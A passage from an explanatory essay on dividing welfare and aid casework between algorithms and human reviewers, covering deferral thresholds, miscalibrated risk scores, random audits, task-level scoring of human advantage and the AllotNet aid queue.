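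Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that a reviewer's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up and then falls as they review more cases. Their program plans referrals over a whole session and keeps the reviewer's workload between a lower and an upper limit. It can therefore decide a moderately difficult case itself to save the reviewer's attention for a harder one.

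Both programs did better than methods that assume people's accuracy stays constant, but the researchers tested them with simulated reviewers. In a real office, a manager who noticed accuracy falling before lunch could also offer a break, which might help more than sending the cases to a machine.

### Cases that look safe

The threshold works only if the machine's reported risk is roughly right, and a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer when a case is unlike its training data. Suppose it reports a 3% risk for the fruit picker with a summer income, when the true risk is 20%. The program compares an expected cost of £60 with the £140 for referral and keeps her case. The true expected cost is £400, so a referral would have saved £260 on average. Lowering the threshold below 3% would send her case to staff, but it would also send them many requests that are safe.

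The council therefore needs to check a random sample of the requests that the program keeps. Staff should decide these before they see the program's answer, or automation bias may lead them to miss its mistakes. Suppose they check 100 of the 8,800, which takes 50 hours. If a factory closure has raised the true risk of error to 20% in 2,000 requests that the program still rates at 3%, the sample should include about 23 of them. The program will have got four or five of those wrong, when a 3% risk would mean fewer than one mistake. That should be enough to prompt an investigation.

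A sample of this size would probably miss the fruit pickers. If 100 of the 8,800 are fruit pickers, the checks will include about one, and the machine may well have decided that case correctly. To protect small groups, the council has to check applicants with unusual incomes or occupations more often, and let applicants ask for a person. German tax offices similarly combine risk flags, random selection and taxpayers' requests.

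Checks take staff time that could go to reviews. In the example with 300 hours, spending 50 of them on checks means letting the machine decide 100 requests with a 30% risk, at an expected cost of £46,000. Without checks, the council can't tell whether a reported risk of 3% is accurate, but managers may be tempted to drop them because most will find nothing wrong.

The council should check its staff's decisions too, because otherwise the 5% remains a guess. Mitrou and colleagues cite a proposal by the legal scholar Yoan Hermstrüwer that people should decide a large random sample of cases instead of the machine, to measure where human and machine decisions differ. A difference doesn't show which decision was right, so other officers would still have to examine the cases where they differ.

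### Scoring human advantage

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, developed a different way to divide work, as part of a study of American employment. They took 19,281 tasks from an official database of occupations and had a language model split them into 99,157 subtasks. Preparing a tax return, for example, includes gathering documents, calculating income, talking to the client and authorising the return. Three language models then judged whether a person would keep an advantage in each subtask at four stages of AI, from older machine learning to AI agents. They could give four reasons:

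- **Physical presence** covers work that needs a body, such as surgery or inspecting a building site.
- **Relational work** depends on a genuine relationship, as in therapy or giving a patient bad news.
- **Institutional authority** applies if the law requires a person, or if the public expects one.
- **Tacit judgement** covers expertise that is hard to put into rules, including responses to new situations.

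The last three roughly match relationships, law and novelty. Moral stakes have no category of their own. The instructions list an ethically novel case under tacit judgement and the need for someone to bear the consequences under institutional authority. Institutional authority also combines legal duties with public expectations. An office sorting real cases should separate these, because it must obey the law but may decide that an expectation is mistaken.

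Splitting tasks between people and machines is useful for a caseload. A machine could add up an applicant's income from her bank statements, and an officer could then phone her and decide. This might allow a careful decision in under 30 minutes.

The scores are a poor guide to which work people should keep. The instructions did not allow human advantage to rise from one stage of AI to the next, and if a model's rating rose, the researchers replaced it with the rating from the previous stage. This makes sense for their purpose, since each stage includes the abilities of the one before. In an office, however, the reasons for using a person can become stronger. A legislature may reserve a decision for professionals, as Arizona did with medical insurance denials, or applicants may learn which phrases get a favorable result from the program. An office that adopted the researchers' assumption would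 never return a case to its staff.

The models' instructions also included the claims that AI agents cannot build trust, empathy or rapport, and cannot replace work that requires legal authority. The models' conclusion that people keep an advantage in relational work therefore partly repeats their instructions. The experiments in which a chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than a stranger's did give some reason to doubt the claim about trust, empathy and rapport.

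### A queue that rejects nobody

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a system for humanitarian aid, where there is rarely enough money for everyone. The system may put households in a queue for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". A person sets the weights on its ethical criteria, can veto its proposals and can ask why it made them.

The system scores each household's needs on seven criteria. It then considers up to 81 ways of helping the household, which differ in amount, duration, frequency and form (cash, vouchers or food). A planner chooses the options that meet the most need per dollar until the budget runs out.

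Nowak intends to get the weights from people in many countries who work through dilemmas about aid. So far the model has learned only from about 5.6 million simulated sessions, in which Nowak fixed the participants' moral preferences beforehand. It passed all 16 planned checks and recovered the correct ranking of the criteria. This is good evidence that the software can find the kind of preferences Nowak built into the data, but it can't show whether real people's judgements have that structure or whether aid workers would make better decisions with the queue.

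A demonstration with 400,000 simulated households and a $12 million budget shows a weakness in the rule against rejection. Only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest moral scores received a plan. The other 616 were about as needy, but their basic living costs were typically about 55% higher, largely because the families were bigger. One household ranked 221,544th did receive a plan, because a small payment could close its gap.

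Nowak reports these results openly and traces them to the planner's objective. But if staff reviewed only the plans they were given, the 616 households would get nothing, even though neither the machine nor a person had rejected them. A ban on automatic rejection should therefore also cover cases that never reach the front of the queue. The system could show reviewers the neediest households it has left out and require a person to give a reason before the money goes elsewhere.

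### What a reviewer needs

The person reviewing a case should be able to open the original documents and contact the applicant. With only a summary and a risk score, she can't find a mistake that began with a missing payslip. Mitrou and colleagues add that reviewers have to understand the algorithm and the law as well as the applicant's situation.

She also needs as much time as the council assumed when it set its threshold. If the 5% error rate came from 30-minute reviews, a manager who allows only 15 minutes can't keep using that threshold. Even with enough time, she won't catch everything. Mitrou and colleagues cite an experiment in which even experienced people missed some of an algorithm's wrong suggestions, and they recommend measures such as a second reviewer. In the council's example, a second 30-minute review would bring the staff cost to £80. If it cut the error rate from 5% to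 2%, the expected cost of a referral would fall from £140 to £120, so the extra review would pay for itself. It probably wouldn't if the second reviewer had already read the first one's conclusion.

The caseworker should have the authority to change the result as easily as she can confirm it. If she needs a supervisor's permission to waive a debt but not to refuse a waiver, the council has made refusal easier.

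Finally, she should record a reason whether or not she agrees with the machine, because requiring reasons only for overrides would encourage her to agree. One sentence naming the fact that settled the case is enough. The council can compare these reasons with appeals and random checks to update its estimates of human error.

A council also has to train people to become good reviewers. Dominski and colleagues found that between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8% for each standard-deviation rise in its exposure to AI. The decline came mostly from office and customer service jobs. They don't claim that AI caused it. A council that gives every simple request to a machine will have few cases on which new staff can learn, so it may need to keep some for trainees, even though the cost calculation favors giving them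 all to the machine.
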